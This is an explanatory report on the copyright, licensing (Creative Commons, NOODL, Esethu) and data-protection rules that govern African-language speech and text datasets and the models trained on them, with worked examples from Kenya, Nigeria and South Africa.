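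Parliament could also use the delay to fill gaps in the Bill. Adams & Adams' *Constitutional Court Delivers Landmark But Incomplete Copyright Ruling* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the Bill does not mention generative AI and that questions about contract terms remain open. Section 39B, which was not part of the president's referral, would make contract terms unenforceable if they forbid something the Act allows. If it is enacted, website terms could no longer stop a South African researcher from relying on fair use.

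### Why can a lawful copy be unlawful to share?

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs the copying that happens there. If the Dutch university in the JW300 example sent its copy to a partner in Johannesburg, the European exception would not protect the partner, who would need a South African exception for the new copy. Nor would it protect someone in Lagos who downloaded a copy from a public host, because Nigerian law would govern that download.

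The length of copyright also differs by country. D. O. Fagunwa, who wrote the Yoruba novel *Ogboju Ode Ninu Igbo Irunmale*, died in December 1963. Kenya and South Africa protect a book for 50 years after the author's death, so his copyright there expired at the end of 2013. Nigeria protects it for 70 years, until the end of 2033. The Nairobi university could lawfully publish the novel's text in Kenya today, but its partner in Lagos could not put the same file online without permission. A Yoruba–English parallel corpus that included Wole Soyinka's 1968 translation could not be published without permission until much later, because the translation has its own copyright.

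American datasets carry the same risk for African users. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) describes a collection of pre-1931 newspapers that are free of copyright in the United States, but warns that some may still be protected elsewhere. A "public domain" label is therefore incomplete unless it names the country where it applies.

For every source text, a team should record the owner, the permission or exception it relies on, and the country where that exception applies. If the permission or exception covers analysis but not publication, the team can often publish something such as word counts or a list of links instead of the text, and leave each user to check the law that applies to them.

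### The public broadcaster's archive

Copyright exceptions don't oblige owners to hand over their material. South Africa's public broadcaster has decades of speech in the country's official languages, much of it spontaneous. When researchers asked for data, the broadcaster insisted on a licensing deal, Okorie and Marivate report.

The broadcaster was within its rights, as it generally owns the copyright in its broadcasts. The research exception in South Africa's Act covers broadcasts (section 18) but not sound recordings (section 17). A researcher who recorded a programme off air for her own study would therefore be in a better legal position than one who wanted to copy old studio tapes, though neither could republish the audio. The broadcaster also may not own all the rights it would need to license the archive, which contains music, scripts and callers' voices.

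The argument that taxpayers should not pay twice applies to these programmes too. But the broadcaster needs income, and a free release could mainly benefit large foreign companies. Okorie and Marivate doubt that a non-commercial licence would work as a compromise, because an owner can hardly track its data once someone has used it to train a model.

The researchers may have a better chance if they ask only for news bulletins that staff wrote and read during a limited period, and offer transcripts in return. The broadcaster could use the transcripts to search its archive, which would give it a reason to agree without selling the data. The contract would also need to state whether the team may release a model trained on the recordings, since a licence to hold them doesn't necessarily allow that.

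### What do traditional-knowledge laws protect?

Copyright suits community stories badly because it looks for an author and expires. Three African instruments fill part of the gap.

| Instrument | Status | Closest it comes to covering language |
|---|---|---|
| Swakopmund Protocol, 2010 | In force since 2015 for states that joined, including Rwanda | Stories, riddles and other verbal expressions; "words, signs, names, and symbols" |
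| Kenya, Protection of Traditional Knowledge and Cultural Expressions Act, 2016 | In force | The same list (s. 2) |
| South Africa, Indigenous Knowledge Act 6 of 2019 | Signed in 2019; starts on a date the president proclaims | "phonetic or verbal expressions" (s. 1) |

The Swakopmund Protocol is a treaty of the African Regional Intellectual Property Organization. Kenya has signed it but was not listed among the states that have joined, and Nigeria and South Africa don't belong to the organisation. Nigeria protects expressions of folklore through its Copyright Act instead. A team working in South Africa should check whether the president has brought the 2019 Act into force before relying on it.

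The protocol and the Kenyan Act protect a cultural expression if it comes from creative, cumulative activity and is characteristic of a community that has maintained it. Outsiders generally need the community's prior informed consent to use the expression outside its customary setting. South Africa's Act would give communities the benefits of commercial use and a right to acknowledgement.

Suppose a Dholuo contributor tells the Luanda Magere legend when the app asks for a story. She can consent to the use of her voice and license her own telling, but she can't consent for the whole Luo community. A CC BY release that lets a company sell the story could therefore breach Kenya's Act even though her consent form is valid. The team could avoid the problem by asking contributors to describe their day instead, or by agreeing with community representatives beforehand which stories it may publish.

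The best argument that a community could use these laws to control Dholuo itself rests on the definitions, which include words and phonetic expressions. A community creates its language together, hands it down and identifies with it, the argument goes, so if a single traditional name can qualify, the whole vocabulary should too.

The narrower reading is more convincing. All three definitions list forms of cultural expression, such as stories and songs, and "words" appears beside names and symbols, which suggests that it refers to particular words with cultural meaning. On this reading, a sacred name could qualify, but the ordinary Dholuo word for maize would not. UNESCO's 2003 convention on intangible heritage makes a similar distinction by protecting oral traditions, "including language as a vehicle" of that heritage. The broad reading would also require outsiders to get consent before publishing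 a grammar or teaching a language class.

It would be hard to decide who should give that consent. Nekoto and colleagues list about 98 million speakers of Kiswahili, spread over several countries, and 200,000 of Damara, which is spoken mainly in Namibia. A Damara council might speak for its community, but no single body could speak for all Kiswahili speakers. Even if Damara speakers had a representative, an ordinary sentence, such as one about the weather, would still not be a traditional cultural expression.

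So these laws can protect a praise poem in a speech dataset but not the thousands of picture descriptions around it. People who want more control for language communities have therefore proposed new approaches. At the workshop summarised in *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*, Melissa Omino called for community ownership rather than consent alone. Deshni Govender suggested building on cultural and indigenous rights, with the Nagoya Protocol as a possible model. That treaty requires users of genetic resources, such as medicinal plants, to share benefits with the countries that provide them. It does not apply to languages, so for now a community that wants a return from ordinary speech data has to get it through a contract or licence.

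## Can a licence keep data open and return benefits to speakers?

Standard open licences keep a dataset open, but none of them requires users to pay the people who made it. Two newer African licences, NOODL and Esethu, require some users to give money or other help in return. Few datasets carry either licence so far, and both would be hard to enforce abroad.

### What do the Creative Commons licences allow?

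Most open African-language datasets carry a Creative Commons licence, as van Gassen notes. Four of them matter most.

| Licence | Must users give credit? | Is commercial use allowed? | Condition on publishing a changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | No | Yes | None |
| CC BY | Yes | Yes | Keep the credit and note the changes |
| CC BY-SA ("share-alike") | Yes | Yes | Use the same licence or a compatible one |
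| CC BY-NC ("non-commercial") | Yes | No | Keep the non-commercial limit |

CC BY-NC lets the owner sell commercial licences separately. But it bars commercial use by a two-person startup in Kisumu as well as by Google, and users often can't tell what counts as commercial.

CC BY-SA does little for individual speakers, although it seems to offer something in return. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) lists the licences of four Masakhane projects. Three used CC BY, while MakerereNLP, which produced text and speech datasets, used CC BY-SA.

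Suppose an unpaid volunteer in Kampala recorded an hour of speech for MakerereNLP. A company could train a voice assistant on the dataset and sell subscriptions in Kampala, and the CC BY-SA licence would not entitle the volunteer to a fee or a discount. The company would have to offer corrected transcripts under the same licence only if it published them. Whether share-alike also applies to the trained model is a separate question.

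Okorie and Omino tell a similar story about an invented team whose funder chooses CC0. A large company turns the team's 20-language corpus into a translation tool that the contributors can't afford. The story draws on conversations with African researchers between 2019 and 2024, so it is good evidence of what dataset makers fear, but not of an actual product. In a real project, *WaxalNet*, native speakers checked the output as unpaid volunteers, and those who did enough were offered co-authorship. Most of the project's models are licensed under CC BY, which allows commercial use.

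### A merger that fails

Developers often combine small datasets to get enough training data. If they edit the material into one new dataset and publish it, the result has to satisfy every licence involved.

| Licences of the two sources | Licence that works for the merged dataset |
|---|---|
| CC0 and CC BY | CC BY |
| CC BY and CC BY-SA | CC BY-SA |
| CC BY and CC BY-NC | CC BY-NC |
| CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC | None, unless an owner gives extra permission |

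A team in Ibadan could run into the last case if it mixed sentences from two Yoruba sources, corrected the tone marks and wanted to publish the result as one file. One source is WAXAL, whose Yoruba scripts and recordings come from the Nigerian company Media Trust, under CC BY-SA according to the dataset's page. The other is *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* (2026), which contains 24,905 Yoruba sentences under CC BY-NC.

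If the team chooses CC BY-SA, it gives companies permission for commercial use that the ÌròyìnSpeech owners never gave. If it chooses CC BY-NC, it bans commercial use of Media Trust's material, and the share-alike terms forbid adding that restriction. Giving the file away free doesn't resolve the conflict, which is about what the next user may do.

The team can still merge the texts privately for non-commercial research. To publish, it could keep the two sources as separate files, each under its own licence, and add a program that combines them on the user's computer. Or it could ask one of the owners for permission.

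Sources can be separated only if someone kept track of them. According to the ÌròyìnSpeech project's records, about 11,000 of its sentences came from two earlier corpora with non-commercial terms. Editors had since split, shortened and reworded them, and a search found only 65 exact matches and 921 close ones. The team therefore put the whole corpus under CC BY-NC, although more than half of it apparently came from other sources. Some of the sentences are also in Mozilla's Common Voice under CC0, and the new restriction can't apply to those.

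Even the licence terms of the two earlier corpora are confusing. *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* gives non-commercial terms for one of them, MasakhaNER 2.0, while Okorie and Omino list the MasakhaNER project under CC BY. The accounts may describe different versions, but a user who checked only one account could choose the wrong licence.

### Two audits of African datasets

Van Gassen audited the licences of more than twenty corpus families, sorted them into six tiers of compatibility and applied the tiers to the Kituba, Zarma and Moore languages. The audit documents four kinds of failure, each with an example.

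| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The owner prohibits the use | JW300 |
| A single label hides several licences | WAXAL |
| A CC BY label hides a ban on sharing changed versions | Tanzil, a collection of Quran translations |
| The sources have disappeared | The Congolese Radio Corpus, where 402 of 405 source links no longer work |

Tanzil's hidden restriction is a NoDerivatives clause. In the current Creative Commons licences, this clause lets a researcher split the text into tokens or label its grammar privately, but not publish the result. Since most language datasets consist of processed text, the clause makes a source nearly useless for a public dataset. When the link to a source is dead, nobody can check what its owner allowed.

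The audit shows that these failures happen, but not how common they are. Van Gassen didn't draw a random sample, and licence pages can change after an audit.

Diack and colleagues write that the whole WAXAL collection is under CC BY 4.0, but *WaxalNLP*, the dataset's page on Hugging Face, lists a licence for each partner. In the version last updated in January 2026, only the University of Ghana's data carries CC BY. The other partners' data carries CC BY-SA, which covers 14 of the 19 speech recognition languages. *WaxalNet*, a later work, repeats the paper's description of the licence.

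The choice between CC BY and CC BY-SA matters most to someone who wants to publish an improved version of a dataset. A company that corrected WAXAL's Luganda transcripts could sell them under closed terms if the licence is CC BY, but would breach CC BY-SA by doing the same.

The dataset page is the better guide, because the partners own their data and Google could offer only what each of them agreed to. Google also tells users there to check the licence for each language. The partners may have agreed to CC BY later, in which case the page is out of date. Until Google corrects one of the two statements, it is safer for users to follow CC BY-SA for every language except the Ghanaian ones, since anyone who meets the conditions of CC BY-SA also meets those of CC BY.

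Other datasets have the same problem. Digital Divide Data labels its 70 hours of Luhya speech, *ddd-kenya-luhya-70hrs-asr* (2026), as CC BY 4.0, but also limits the data to research and forbids redistribution without written permission. Both limits contradict CC BY, so a careful user would ask the company which terms it meant.

The second audit is much larger but harder to interpret. The Data Science Law Lab at the University of Pretoria compiled legal and governance information on 249 African language technology projects, which students analysed in three 2026 papers, all titled *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*. Gordon and Madekufamba (2026) describe the Lab's dataset as the source. Kolobe and Monyebodi (2026) scored each project on its copyright status, the clarity of its licence, its legal basis for use and whether anyone had analysed the intellectual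 property. They rated 144 projects, or 58%, as medium risk. Ngobeni and Hailu (2026) turned 38 legal variables into a score from 0 to 8 and placed most projects at medium to high risk.

These scores mainly measure paperwork. A project with every permission it needs can still score badly if nobody wrote the permissions down, and a well-documented project may have misunderstood the law. Kolobe and Monyebodi also trained a statistical model that predicted the risk category well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.88. But they assigned the categories using their own scoring rule, so this result shows that the model learned the rule, not that high-risk projects get into legal trouble.

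The Lab's underlying records would be more useful than the scores, because they could show which licences projects chose and where permissions were missing. The Lab also helped create NOODL, so it has an interest in showing that existing licences work badly. That is a reason to check its records independently, though van Gassen found some of the same problems in a separate audit.

### What does NOODL require?

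Okorie, Omino and their colleagues launched the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) in Dakar in September 2024. It builds on Creative Commons terms but sets different conditions for richer and poorer countries. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* summarises the licence section by section.

Under NOODL, a user in a developing country gets a free, irrevocable licence to use, change and share the dataset. The user must credit the provider and release any changed version under the same licence or a compatible one. A user elsewhere must give the provider a payment or another benefit before using the data. Okorie and Omino suggest access to computers or a joint project as alternatives to money.

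According to *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026), the NOODL licence defines a "developing country" as any country that the World Bank doesn't classify as high-income. This is easy to check, but national income is a poor measure of a user's resources. Tarkowski points out that, as of April 2026, Chinese companies got the free terms while American ones didn't. A billion-dollar company in Shenzhen would therefore be exempt from the benefit that a small charity in Portugal would owe. If the World Bank moved China into the high-income group, NOODL would give existing Chinese users five years to comply before they became liable.

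CIPIT describes the recipient as a person or entity that is "a citizen and resident in a Developing Country". A Kenyan student in Berlin is a citizen but not a resident, so she might owe a benefit for using recordings of her own language. An American company's Nairobi subsidiary might qualify for the free terms and then build products for its parent. The definition can also extend to people it doesn't expressly cover, which gives the provider some room to help the student but makes the result harder to predict.

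The benefit is also undefined until the provider sets it. Tarkowski considers this part of the licence underdeveloped and asks for more examples of how it should work. For users in high-income countries, NOODL is closer to an invitation to negotiate than an open licence, because they must contact the provider before using the data.

Accounts of NOODL differ on commercial use. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may use the data commercially only outside Africa and the developing world. They want to keep people from having to buy products built from their own contributions. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text.

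As NOODL's designers describe the licence, a Kisumu startup could sell a Dholuo voice assistant to Kenyans in London but not to those in Kisumu. That would protect contributors from being charged, but also shut a local company out of its main market. A startup should get the provider's written agreement before building a product on NOODL data.

### Must the data stay in developing countries?

CIPIT tells users in developing countries, on its *NOODL* page, to "keep data within developing nations". This is stricter than the terms it summarises. The main permission covers sharing within developing nations, but a separate condition requires anyone who shares or exports the data to other countries to first verify the recipient's location. That condition would have no purpose if all exports were forbidden.

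The most sensible reading is that a Nairobi researcher may freely pass the dataset to a colleague in Accra or Delhi. She may pass it to a colleague in Leiden only after checking the colleague's location, and the colleague must give the provider a benefit before using it. The main permission could be read more strictly, so sending the colleague to the provider for a copy would be safer.

CIPIT's summary includes no rule about where users must keep their servers, so NOODL doesn't appear to require data localisation. It also doesn't replace any localisation rule that already applies. If the recordings are personal data, the researcher also has to meet Kenya's conditions for a cross-border transfer.

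Before NOODL, Creative Commons offered a Developing Nations licence that gave free permission only within developing countries. It withdrew the licence in 2007, but ScanCode LicenseDB still archives the text. NOODL also tells users in richer countries how they can get permission.

### How does Esethu divide users?

Lelapa AI, a South African language technology company, took part in the early discussions about NOODL and argued for a different dividing line. Members of its team thought grouping all developing countries together ignored differences in power among them. Their own licence, Esethu, separates Africa from everywhere else.

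In Lelapa AI's *A Global First*, research lead Jenalea Rajab says that African entities may use the Esethu data commercially, while revenue from non-African companies pays for new local datasets. Lelapa AI also published another version of the announcement, in which Rajab's quotation mentions neither group, only "ethical commercial use". A company that wants to use the data should therefore rely on the licence, not on either announcement.

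| User | NOODL | Esethu, as first announced |
|---|---|---|
| Startup in Kisumu | No payment; local sales disputed | Commercial use open |
| Company in India or China | No payment, under the April 2026 income test | Expected to pay for commercial use |
| Company in the United States | Benefit before any use | Expected to pay for commercial use |

The Esethu licence closes the gap for Chinese companies, but its terms are more demanding for a small company in Nepal than for a large bank in Johannesburg. Neither licence bases its terms on the user's size. Doing so would be fairer but harder to check.

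*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the licence with its first dataset, ViXSD, which contains 10 hours of isiXhosa read aloud by eight speakers. Lelapa AI asks people for their contact details before they can download it. The announced plan is to spend revenue on further data collection. That could benefit isiXhosa speakers as a group, but it isn't the same as paying the eight people who made the recordings.

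### How did DhoNam's contributors choose NOODL?

The first dataset released under NOODL is DhoNam, a set of recordings of Dholuo speakers reading sentences aloud. The project made it in October and November 2025 with support from the Mozilla Foundation and the German development programme FAIR Forward. Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence's *DhoNam* (2025) gives the release date as 20 December.

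Contributors had more say in the licence than contributors to most projects do. In workshops, they learned how different licences work and helped design the rules for sharing the dataset. Tarkowski says the contributors decided to adopt NOODL, while Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* page says only that community representatives "helped determine" the most suitable licence.

The representatives' choice was not entirely open. According to Maseno University, the programme was set up to create and test a new community-centred licence, and CIPIT, which helped to write NOODL, advised the representatives. They may well have preferred NOODL even with neutral advice, but the process did not test this.

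The representatives also could not speak for all of the roughly five million Dholuo speakers. At the workshop summarised in *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*, Omino distinguished language communities, who preserve a language, from data communities, who create datasets. DhoNam's process gave the data community a say. Someone in Siaya who took no part would have no obvious way to object to the licence or claim a share of the benefits.

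Adoption has been slow. In an April 2026 analysis commissioned by Mozilla, Tarkowski described NOODL as a single licence applied to a single dataset. *Mafoko* (2025), which describes open terminology lists for South African languages, cites both NOODL's website and the Esethu paper and may be a second user, but the citations alone don't establish that. No later NOODL release appears to have followed by early December 2026, and there is no public record of a company in a high-income country providing a benefit for DhoNam.

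### Equal or tiered terms?

The main argument for equal terms is that people can use the data without asking permission. A student in Kisumu and a company in California can both tell from "CC BY" what they may do. With NOODL, each may have to work out where a partner counts as resident, and the provider needs staff to set benefits and answer requests. Okorie and Omino acknowledge that another licence could confuse researchers who already have too many to choose from.

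Data is also easier to merge when its licence gives every user the same terms. A team could add CC BY recordings from AfriVoices-KE to DhoNam and publish the result under NOODL, with credit. It couldn't do the same with WAXAL's Dholuo recordings, because CC BY-SA forbids the extra conditions that NOODL imposes. It also couldn't move DhoNam's recordings into a CC BY collection. A dataset under a tiered licence can therefore include some open data, but its own data can't be added to open collections, which is a loss for African developers too.

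Funders' rules also favour the same terms for all users. Creative Commons reports that funders often require CC BY or CC0, which leaves little room for community licences. According to the WAXAL page, Google and the Gates Foundation provided funding under an agreement to make the data openly accessible. In the four-country example, the Nairobi university would breach its CC BY grant condition if it chose NOODL without the foundation's agreement. Okorie and Omino want funders to let grantees choose from a range of open licences. A funder could do that at little cost by accepting a tiered licence when a team explains who will manage it.

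The argument for tiered terms is based on unequal resources. A company with its own data centres can train on a new dataset and reach the market while a local team is still applying for a grant. Tarkowski argues that the company's product can crowd out local products before they are ready, so the same permissions lead to very different results. Creative Commons itself accepts that its licences can't prevent extractive reuse once material is open.

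Okorie and Omino support this with a 2022 judgment of South Africa's Constitutional Court, which held that copyright law could not treat blind readers as if they had the same access to books as everyone else. The principle is useful, but the comparison has limits. The case concerned the state's duty not to discriminate, and the remedy removed a barrier for people with disabilities, whereas NOODL is a private licence that adds a barrier for users in richer countries.

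The proposed remedy is less convincing than the diagnosis. Tiered terms can return value only if a company needs the dataset they cover, and for Dholuo it has alternatives. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours of Dholuo under CC0. Only 30 of those hours have passed validation and they come from 46 speakers, but AfriVoices-KE adds many more under CC BY. A company that doesn't want to negotiate over DhoNam can train on both.

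A provider has more bargaining power when its data is scarce, as with medical conversations or a language nobody else has recorded. Tiered terms make most sense for such data, provided an institution can manage them for years. For ordinary sentences in a language with open alternatives, CC BY will probably do more good. The team can benefit speakers in other ways, mainly by paying contributors properly for their time, which doesn't depend on anyone downloading the data later.

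### Who could sue if a company ignored the terms?

If an American company copied DhoNam onto servers in Virginia, trained a Dholuo product and gave nothing back, the dataset provider would have to bring the claim, because under NOODL the company owes the benefit to the provider. A speaker could sue under the licence only if she owned some of the rights in the dataset. The Dholuo community could not sue as a group unless it had formed an association or trust and received rights from the provider.

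Even if the provider won, the speakers would need a second agreement, besides the licence, to receive any of the money. NOODL's designers offer the African Dataset Creation Split Sheet for this, which records each contributor's work and percentage at the start. A project with hundreds of readers could instead agree to spend the money on something the readers choose together, such as training at a local college.

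The provider's most likely claim is for copyright infringement. In Kenya, copyright in a sound recording normally belongs to whoever arranged the recording, which here could be Maseno University. Copyright may also cover the sentences and the selection of material. Nobody owns the sound system or grammar of Dholuo, so a company that learned these from other sources would owe nothing.

A licence can set conditions only on acts that need permission. If an American court decided that a company's training on the data was fair use, the company would not have needed NOODL. A Dutch university with lawful access to the files could rely on the European research exception for text and data mining, whatever NOODL's terms were. NOODL's requirement to return benefits may therefore be weakest where most of the users who owe them are.

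The provider could also sue for breach of contract, which doesn't depend on copyright in the same way. But it would have to prove that the company had accepted the licence terms, as with the website terms in the JW300 case. An access form with a name, a date and a box to tick would help, as would a signed agreement for larger users.

Since the copying happened in Virginia, the provider would probably have to sue in the United States under American copyright law. Unless it had registered the copyright there in time, it could recover only its proven losses or the company's profits from the infringement, not damages set by statute. An unspecified benefit is hard to value in court, so a provider that publishes a price list for companies would have a much better measure of what it lost.

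If the company also distributed the recordings in Kenya, the provider could sue there, which would be cheaper. But if the company had no assets in Kenya, the provider would need a foreign court to recognise the judgment before collecting anything.

Many cases would never get that far, because the provider wouldn't know that a company had used the data. Okorie and Omino admit that licensors may be unable to trace people who break the terms of a public licence. They propose that governments set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's datasets. A rule that made developers disclose their training data would help a provider like Maseno more than stricter wording in the licence, because the provider would at least know whom to ask for payment.

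## How do the rules apply when the data trains a model?

Training a model on personal data counts as processing, so whoever does it needs a legal ground and must follow the same principles as the team that made the recordings. Suppose a woman in Kano records an hour of Hausa for the four-country project after being told that it will help to build speech recognition. A company in Lagos downloads the published dataset and uses her recordings to train a synthetic voice that answers calls for a bank. Her relatives phone the bank and recognise her voice. The dataset's CC BY licence permits commercial reuse, but it covers only copyright, so the company still needs a legal ground for processing her recordings.

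Nigeria has the most detailed rules for training models on data. They are in the Nigeria Data Protection Commission's *NDP Act GAID 2025* (2025), a directive that supplements the country's data protection Act. The directive replaced Nigeria's 2019 regulation, according to Anigbogu's *From principles to practice*.

### A legal ground for training

The company decided to build the voice, so it is a controller and needs its own legal ground. It has no contract with the speaker, and her consent covered only speech recognition, so the remaining ground is legitimate interests. Article 26 of the directive requires the company to complete a written assessment before it starts. Under article 17, audits will strictly scrutinise any controller that relies on a ground other than consent, unless factors such as security or public welfare support the choice.

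The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies the usual legitimate-interest test of purpose, necessity and balance to AI, including whether the developer had a less intrusive way to reach the same end. The opinion does not bind anyone in Nigeria, but the legitimate-interest ground works in much the same way under Nigerian law.

Offering an automated phone service in Hausa is a real and lawful interest. The company would have trouble showing necessity, because it could hire a voice actor. It would probably also lose on the balance of interests, because the speaker had no reason to expect this use. According to the EDPB, mentioning a use in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that people can reasonably expect it.

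A company that trains a speech recogniser has a much better argument on necessity. *WaxalNet* tested whether recordings in other languages could replace recordings in the language itself. For each of seven languages, the team fine-tuned (further trained) a model on the other 18 languages in the collection, which made it 6 to 47 percentage points worse at transcribing the missing language. Giving a larger model ten transcribed examples worked better, but it still made about 19 more errors per hundred words than a model trained on the language. A Hausa recogniser therefore probably needs Hausa speech, though this does not prove it needs every speaker in the dataset.

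### Is a synthetic voice compatible with the original purpose?

Article 18 of the Nigerian directive requires consent for any further use that is incompatible with the original purpose. Under the first schedule, a new use is compatible if it helps achieve that purpose or is "an innovative progression" of it. The schedule also rules out a use that overrides the person's rights and interests and has no basis in law or public policy.

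Synthetic speech differs too much from speech recognition for the company to argue convincingly that one is a progression of the other, even if both belong to the same technology. A recogniser turns anyone's speech into text without needing to reproduce a particular person's voice, whereas synthetic speech imitates her voice to produce sentences she never said.

South African law would probably lead to the same result through a different test. Under section 15 of its Act, the test depends on how closely the two purposes are related, the kind of information, how the controller collected it and how the new use would affect the person. In Kenya, the research provision might cover a university study of synthetic Dholuo, but it would not cover a bank's product, which also needs express consent for commercial use.

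| New use of recordings made "to build speech recognition" | Compatible? |
|---|---|
| Training a more accurate recogniser | Yes |
| Training a recogniser for a company's call centre | Arguably, though the commercial use may need its own consent |
| Training a synthetic voice blended from many speakers | Doubtful |
| Training a synthetic voice that copies one speaker | No |
| Training software to identify speakers | No |

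The new use can also change how the law classifies the recordings. Voice-cloning software often reduces a clip to a set of numbers that describe how the speaker sounds. In Kenya, a company that took this step could no longer argue that it holds only a plain recording. In Nigeria, a company that only wants to copy a voice might still avoid the stricter rules for sensitive data, because it isn't trying to identify the speaker.

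### Minimisation, accuracy and security

The Nigerian directive defines the minimum necessary as the least data essential to the purpose. A speech recogniser needs recordings of many speakers to work for people outside its training data, but a synthetic voice can be built from recordings of one consenting person. The company therefore has no reason to keep the other 249 Hausa speakers' files for a synthetic voice.

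Some data collected for training also goes unused. Gatere excluded 25,277 Dholuo clips from training, but C-elo Labs kept them so that a later transcription campaign could repair them. A Nigerian company would need a similar current purpose to keep such clips. Under article 49 of the directive, if no other time limit applies, the company must stop storing the data within six months of achieving the original purpose.

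Accuracy depends first on the transcripts. Gatere found that cleaning had turned annotation marks such as "[pause]" into what looked like spoken Kalenjin words. When the correct text was uncertain, the project dropped the whole clip, because deleting only the doubtful phrase could leave the transcript shorter than the audio.

A model can also produce inaccurate data about the people who use it. Native speakers who checked output for *WaxalNet* found that the Whisper models got stuck repeating words in 14 of the 19 languages. An automatic count found such loops in 1.2% of clips for the smallest model. If a clinic used that model to transcribe a consultation, an invented word could become a false entry about the patient. The synthetic voice raises a different problem, because callers who recognise the speaker may think she works for the bank, and the directive requires that data not mislead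 about the person.

The company has to secure the trained model as well as the audio. Anyone who steals the voice model can use it to say anything in the speaker's voice, and she cannot replace her voice as she could a password. Section 40 of Nigeria's Act gives the company 72 hours to report a breach likely to put people at risk. C-elo Labs keeps its model repositories private and never sends storage credentials or model file paths to users' browsers, though Gatere acknowledges that some access controls are incomplete.

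### Do trained weights contain personal data?

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives the right output most of the time. Recordings can't be played directly from a file of weights, but a model can memorise particular items from its training data, that is, reproduce them as well as general patterns. This happens most easily with items repeated many times during training.

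*Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models* (Amid, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a speech recogniser trained on English audiobooks. The researchers covered the names in training clips with noise and checked what the model wrote in the gaps. It wrote the correct name 11.8% of the time, and some name from the training data 55.2% of the time. A recogniser trained on farmers' stories might fill a gap with a real neighbour's name in the same way. In the study, randomly removing words from the audio during training greatly reduced the leak without much loss of accuracy.

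Language models can leak longer passages. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on ChatGPT queries and recovered more than 10,000 pieces of training text word for word. Neither study used an African language or a current model, so the rates may be quite different for a Hausa recogniser today.

Training with fewer passes through the data should leave a model less opportunity to memorise a clip. *WaxalNet* did not measure memorisation, but its results suggest that this precaution need not reduce accuracy much. Its single-language models went through their training data 10 to 70 times. One model for all 19 languages went through the pooled data about once, and made only one more error per hundred words on average.

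Lawyers disagree about whether a model's weights count as personal data when the model has memorised personal data from its training set. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a large language model stores no personal data because it keeps only relationships between fragments of words. On this view, a developer who trained a model unlawfully may still keep it. Veale, Binns and Edwards argued in *Algorithms that remember* (2018) that a model may itself count as personal data if an attacker can recover training data from it.

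The EDPB takes a position between the two. It says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and asks authorities to examine each model. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from its weights or obtaining it through queries is insignificant, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. This test applies to every person in the training data, so memorising one speaker's personal data could be enough for a model to fail.

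This approach is the most convincing of the three because experiments show that leakage varies with the training method. It also gives a clear answer for the bank's voice. The EDPB's examples of models that cannot be anonymous include one fine-tuned to mimic a person's voice, since it is designed to reproduce that person.

How the rules apply to a recogniser depends on evidence. The EDPB expects developers to document where the data came from, how they filtered it, and how well the model resisted known attacks, such as membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. A public model needs more testing than one that only employees can use, because nobody knows who will attack it or how.

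African authorities could apply the same reasoning, since Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda define personal data much as Europe does. But they may struggle to check a developer's evidence. Mercy King'ori told TechCabal that regulators' limited capacity has been the main difficulty and that most of these authorities are still young. A team that releases a recogniser should therefore keep its test results in a form non-specialists can follow.

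Under the EU court's later ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, a partner who receives only the weights, and has no reasonable way to identify anyone from them, could argue that they are not personal data for that partner. The argument does not work for a voice that the speaker's relatives recognise, or for a model that anyone can download and attack.

### Sending a model abroad

If a model's weights contain personal data, sending them to another country is a cross-border transfer. Uploading them to Hugging Face then needs the same legal basis as uploading the recordings.

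| Model | Personal data in the weights? | What sending it abroad needs |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voice copying one speaker | Yes | A transfer basis, as for her recordings |
| Recogniser trained on personal stories, with no leak tests | Possibly | Safest to use a transfer basis |
| Recogniser with documented tests and an insignificant risk of leaks | Probably not | No transfer basis, but a record of the tests |

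Nigeria's rules on cross-border transfers are slightly inconsistent. Article 18 of the directive requires consent before personal data goes to a country without a Nigerian adequacy decision, while section 41 of the Act also accepts a contract that protects the data. Article 45 of the directive gives priority to the Act's transfer rules, so a contract should be enough. A company that already needs the speaker's consent for a synthetic voice should ask for consent to export the data at the same time. Article 28 of the directive also requires an impact assessment for cross-border transfers.

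The company could instead keep the weights in Lagos and let foreign customers send text and receive audio. This protects the model from copying, but the audio still sounds like the speaker, so each clip may be her personal data too. The arrangement works better for a speech recogniser, because customers receive only a transcript of their own speech.

Under the EDPB's opinion, a company that acquires someone else's model should also check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. It has to check more closely if its own use creates more risk. If the model is anonymous, unlawful training should not make the later use unlawful, but the developer's claim alone does not prove anonymity.

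### What happens if a speaker withdraws after training?

The speaker in Kano hears the bank's voice, phones the project and withdraws her consent. Her recordings still have some influence on two models, the university's recogniser and the company's synthetic voice. She had agreed only to the recogniser.

For the recogniser, the law clearly requires the university to stop using her recordings. Article 38 of the Nigerian directive gives her a right to erasure when she withdraws consent. It has a research exception, but like Kenya's, this probably would not cover a single speaker. The directive also goes further than Kenya's duty to take reasonable steps, because it obliges a controller that has made data public to "ensure" that third parties erase it when the person asks. The publisher of an open dataset cannot do this when it doesn't know who downloaded the data.

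It is much less clear whether the university must change a recogniser it has already trained. Withdrawal does not make the earlier training unlawful. If the weights are anonymous, they contain none of her personal data to erase. If they do contain it, the right to erasure should cover them, but the directive does not mention retraining. Article 43 directs AI developers to consider synthetic data or tokenisation for data that may not be "amenable to" this right, which suggests the regulator knew erasure might be impossible later.

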